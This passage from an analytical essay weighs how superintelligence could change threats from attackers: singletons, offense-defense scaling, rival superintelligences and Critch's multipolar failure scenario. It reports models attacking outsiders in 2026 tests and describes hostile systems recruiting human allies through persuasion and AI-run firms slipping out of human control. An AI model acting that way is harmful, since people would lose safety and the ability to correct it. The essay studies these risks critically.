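Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that a superintelligence may be the only way to stop the growing number of people who could cause a catastrophe. Some scholars have proposed that states become slightly less liberal and adopt mass surveillance. Torres replies that the technologies arming small groups are also weakening states' ability to enforce the law, so governments might restrict civil liberties and still fail to protect their citizens. Torres sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton", which is a world order run by a friendly superintelligence on the basis of a new social contract. If so, dealing with human attackers, as well as with AI, would require solving the control problem.

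Torres's argument rules out every alternative but one, so it depends on the list of alternatives being complete. People can also make attacks harder without watching everybody, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA, improving vaccines or repairing software. So far, the claim that states are losing control is doubtful too, because deaths from terrorism in 2025 were the lowest since 2007. This doesn't refute Torres's argument, which is about a future in which dangerous technology is much more widespread, but it suggests there is time to try other measures.

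A singleton exists when one decision-making agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its territory (Bostrom, 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine could qualify. A superintelligent singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few basic rules and leaving people to organise everything else. In the preventive policing Bostrom later described, by contrast, human officers still decide whom to question.

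Bostrom's main worry is that a bad singleton would be much harder to escape than a bad state. When one country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and reformers can point to places that are doing better. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere to go and nothing to compare it with. Surveillance and mind-control technology could also make it permanently stable. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but people would have to rely on the singleton to do that.

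Older police states never had enough officers to read everyone's letters, but a superintelligent guardian could examine every message closely. Its owners could misuse it in the ways Bostrom listed, and anyone who broke into the system would get both the surveillance records and the means of enforcement.

Whether a guardian is worth these dangers depends partly on how bad things would be without it. If attackers pose a 1% risk of catastrophe per year, the chance of avoiding one for 75 years is about 47%. A guardian that removed 95% of the danger would raise that chance to about 96%, so people would be safer with it as long as its own chance of causing a catastrophe was below 51%. If attackers pose only a 0.1% risk per year, that limit falls to about 7%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a person who is very worried about terrorists could accept a guardian that someone less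 worried would consider reckless. The calculation also covers only catastrophe, which means a comfortable but permanent dictatorship would count as a success unless its subjects regarded the loss of freedom as a catastrophe.

### How attack and defence scale

AI could suppress attackers without a world government if it made defence easier than attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more. In its model of hacking, a system contains a fixed number of security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. If the system has 100 flaws and each side finds x of them, the attacker ends up with x × (100 − x)/100 usable flaws on average.

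| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

A modest improvement in AI therefore helps the attacker, but a large enough one helps the defender. The same is true in their model of a land invasion. A thin line of troops leaves weak points where an attacker can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army leaves none. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the end of the Maginot Line. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defenders might have done better.

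Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- An attack on a fully defended point achieves almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find a point where it has a clear advantage.
- The whole attack achieves something if it succeeds at one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

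Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because large numbers of defensive missiles would get in one another's way. Suppose each side fires the same number of missiles and each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping its target. On average, two missiles get through if the attacker fires ten, and 20 get through if it fires 100, so increasing both sides' forces equally always helps the attacker. Drone swarms might be different, since defending drones can hover around a target and coordinate with one another, but Garfinkel and Dafoe were unsure.

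They left attacks with pathogens for later work. Their conditions suggest that the answer would depend on the kind of defence. Vaccines that each work against one disease could never cover every pathogen someone might design. Clean indoor air and good protective equipment could block many pathogens at once, including unknown ones, so they come closer to defending every point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI might increase it. The report also warns that work on defence can help attackers, since either side can use a tool that finds software flaws.

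In the hacking model, the number of flaws stays fixed and the defender repairs the ones it finds. If AI also helps companies write software much faster, new flaws could appear as quickly as old ones disappear. But if the attacker and defender use similar AI tools, they would probably find many of the same flaws, leaving the attacker with fewer that the defender has missed.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that more investment in defensive AI will keep helping. It compares how much an attacker and a defender each gain from one more unit of AI. In this model, the attacker's AI can make the defender's AI less effective, and the more AI the defender uses, the more the attacker gains by undermining it. A defender that starts with an advantage can lose some or all of it as its own investment grows. This doesn't contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe's arithmetic, because they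 assumed that finding a flaw decides the outcome. Here the attacker can target the defence itself, and a superintelligent defender would be an extremely attractive target.

Many organisations won't invest enough in security. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. These businesses often spend more only after an attack. AI would also let attackers exploit a flaw sooner after learning of it, so matching today's best defenders would not be enough.

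This neglect can be rational. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a defender that chooses its spending first, knowing that the attacker will respond. The defender may find that removing the attacker's incentive costs more than the attack would. A company that expects to lose $500,000 from an attack would not spend $2 million to prevent the attack. But that choice can be bad for everyone else, because the company's customers may suffer much larger losses that it doesn't have to pay for.

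A superintelligence could defend against small attackers by repairing everyone's software without waiting for the people who manage it. It would need permission to change systems belonging to hospitals, banks and power stations, and a hostile or hacked system with that permission could do enormous damage. Defending against small attackers can therefore require giving one system enough power to become a serious threat itself.

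### Changes in motives

The arrival of a superintelligence could also change how many people want to do harm. People who work with technology have been attacked before. Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs, and his targets included the owner of a computer shop and a professor of computer science. Someone who believed that an AI company was about to kill everyone might see an attack on its staff as self-defence. That person would be a malicious agent trying to prevent omnicide.

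Attacks on AI developers would probably make the danger worse. Killing researchers at one company would leave its rivals free to continue. It would also give developers a reason to work in secret and governments a reason to put them under military protection. Outsiders would then find it harder to notice a planned coup or a dangerous system. Peaceful opposition avoids these problems, and far more people have publicly called for a prohibition on superintelligence than are known to have attacked developers.

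A superintelligence could also create Juergensmeyer's three conditions for seeing a crisis as a cosmic struggle. It could threaten people's identity by doing their work better than they can. Defeat would be unthinkable to people who believed humanity's future was at stake. And if a few companies and governments made all the decisions, voting and protest might seem useless. Torres expected environmental decline to have this effect, but a rapid loss of control to machines could produce it much faster.

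Governments might become more aggressive too. Even a normally cautious state could attack a rival's data centres immediately if it expected that rival to gain permanent dominance within a year. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), a study for the US Marine Corps University's press, considers the possibility that an AI singleton could end war, but also that the attempt to create one could start a war. The leaders who started such a war might be willing to harm others only to avoid defeat.

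A superintelligence that served people well could weaken some motives for violence. It could cure illnesses and make almost everyone rich, which would remove many causes of conflict. It might also talk violent people out of their plans, or recognise that they needed help. This would do less to reduce threats from people who seek status through cruelty, like the members of 764, or who want everyone dead on principle. A hostile system could use the same persuasive skill to recruit human allies, as Karnofsky suggests, turning harmless people into dangerous agents.

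Changes in motive alone would probably matter less than changes in capability. Doubling the number of would-be attackers would roughly double the danger, but a superintelligence could increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe from almost none to thousands, or reduce it to one.

### One superintelligence or several

Rival superintelligences could check one another, but having more of them would also make it more likely that at least one is hostile. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of building a hostile system. With one developer, there is a 1% chance that the world's only superintelligence is hostile. With five developers whose mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one hostile system rises to about 4.9%, while the chance that most are hostile falls to about one in 100,000.

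The balance of attack and defence determines whether five rival superintelligences would be safer than one. Having five would make people much safer if the others could contain a hostile one, but it would make a catastrophe almost five times as likely if a single hostile system could destroy civilisation before the others reacted.

The developers are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they use similar methods and train on much of the same text. In 2026, models from several companies attacked outsiders during tests. A 0.5% chance of a fault shared by all five systems would make a hostile majority about 500 times as likely as it would be if the mistakes were independent.

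Competition could also lead to disaster without any hostile system. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies handing over management to AI to avoid falling behind competitors that do. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another and sell people excellent goods at low prices, so regulators can't point to any harm. By the time people realise that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and industry gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

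Critch then varies the story so that AI replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate to keep up, but the ending is the same each time. He concludes that making one company or system safe might achieve little, because competitive pressure would lead another to take its place. People would also need to reduce that pressure. His story contains no malicious agents, so a forecaster who counted only those would see nothing wrong until very late.

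Critch's scenario requires a long series of failures, and people would have many chances to interrupt it. Governments have sometimes restrained profitable industries even when foreign competitors gained from it. The argument is most worrying if a country that slows down loses its security as well as some of its income, since few governments would accept that. A single superintelligence would avoid this race, but it would have no rival to contain it.

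### Which change would dominate

The conditions for the four changes overlap, but each change would matter most in a different kind of world.

| Conditions | Change that would probably matter most |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent systems don't do what their developers intend, and many copies share the same fault | New machine agents |
| The systems obey their users, many people can get them without safeguards, and attack is easier than defence | Better-armed attackers |
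| The systems obey a small group, rivals can't catch up, and nobody else can refuse the group's orders | Concentrated power |
| The systems are trustworthy, defenders get them first and use them widely, and people can still correct or replace them | Suppressed attackers |

Who poses a threat depends first on whether anyone can control the superintelligence. If nobody can make it do as they intend, it matters much less whether a terrorist, a president or a company owns it. Once developers can control it, the main danger shifts to the people giving it orders. Giving many people access arms more attackers, but restricting access to a few makes a coup easier. Better defences ease this trade-off by limiting the damage a hostile user can do, so more people can safely have access.

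The world could also move from one set of conditions to another. Suppose thieves steal a company's model weights, a criminal group uses them in a devastating attack, and frightened voters let their government take over all advanced AI. Within months, the threat would have moved from a few attackers to a single government. If that government then gave its system control of the police and the army, a hidden fault could make the system itself the main threat. Some of these steps would be very hard to reverse, since nobody can recall stolen weights, and a government with a loyal superintelligence might never have to give up its emergency powers.
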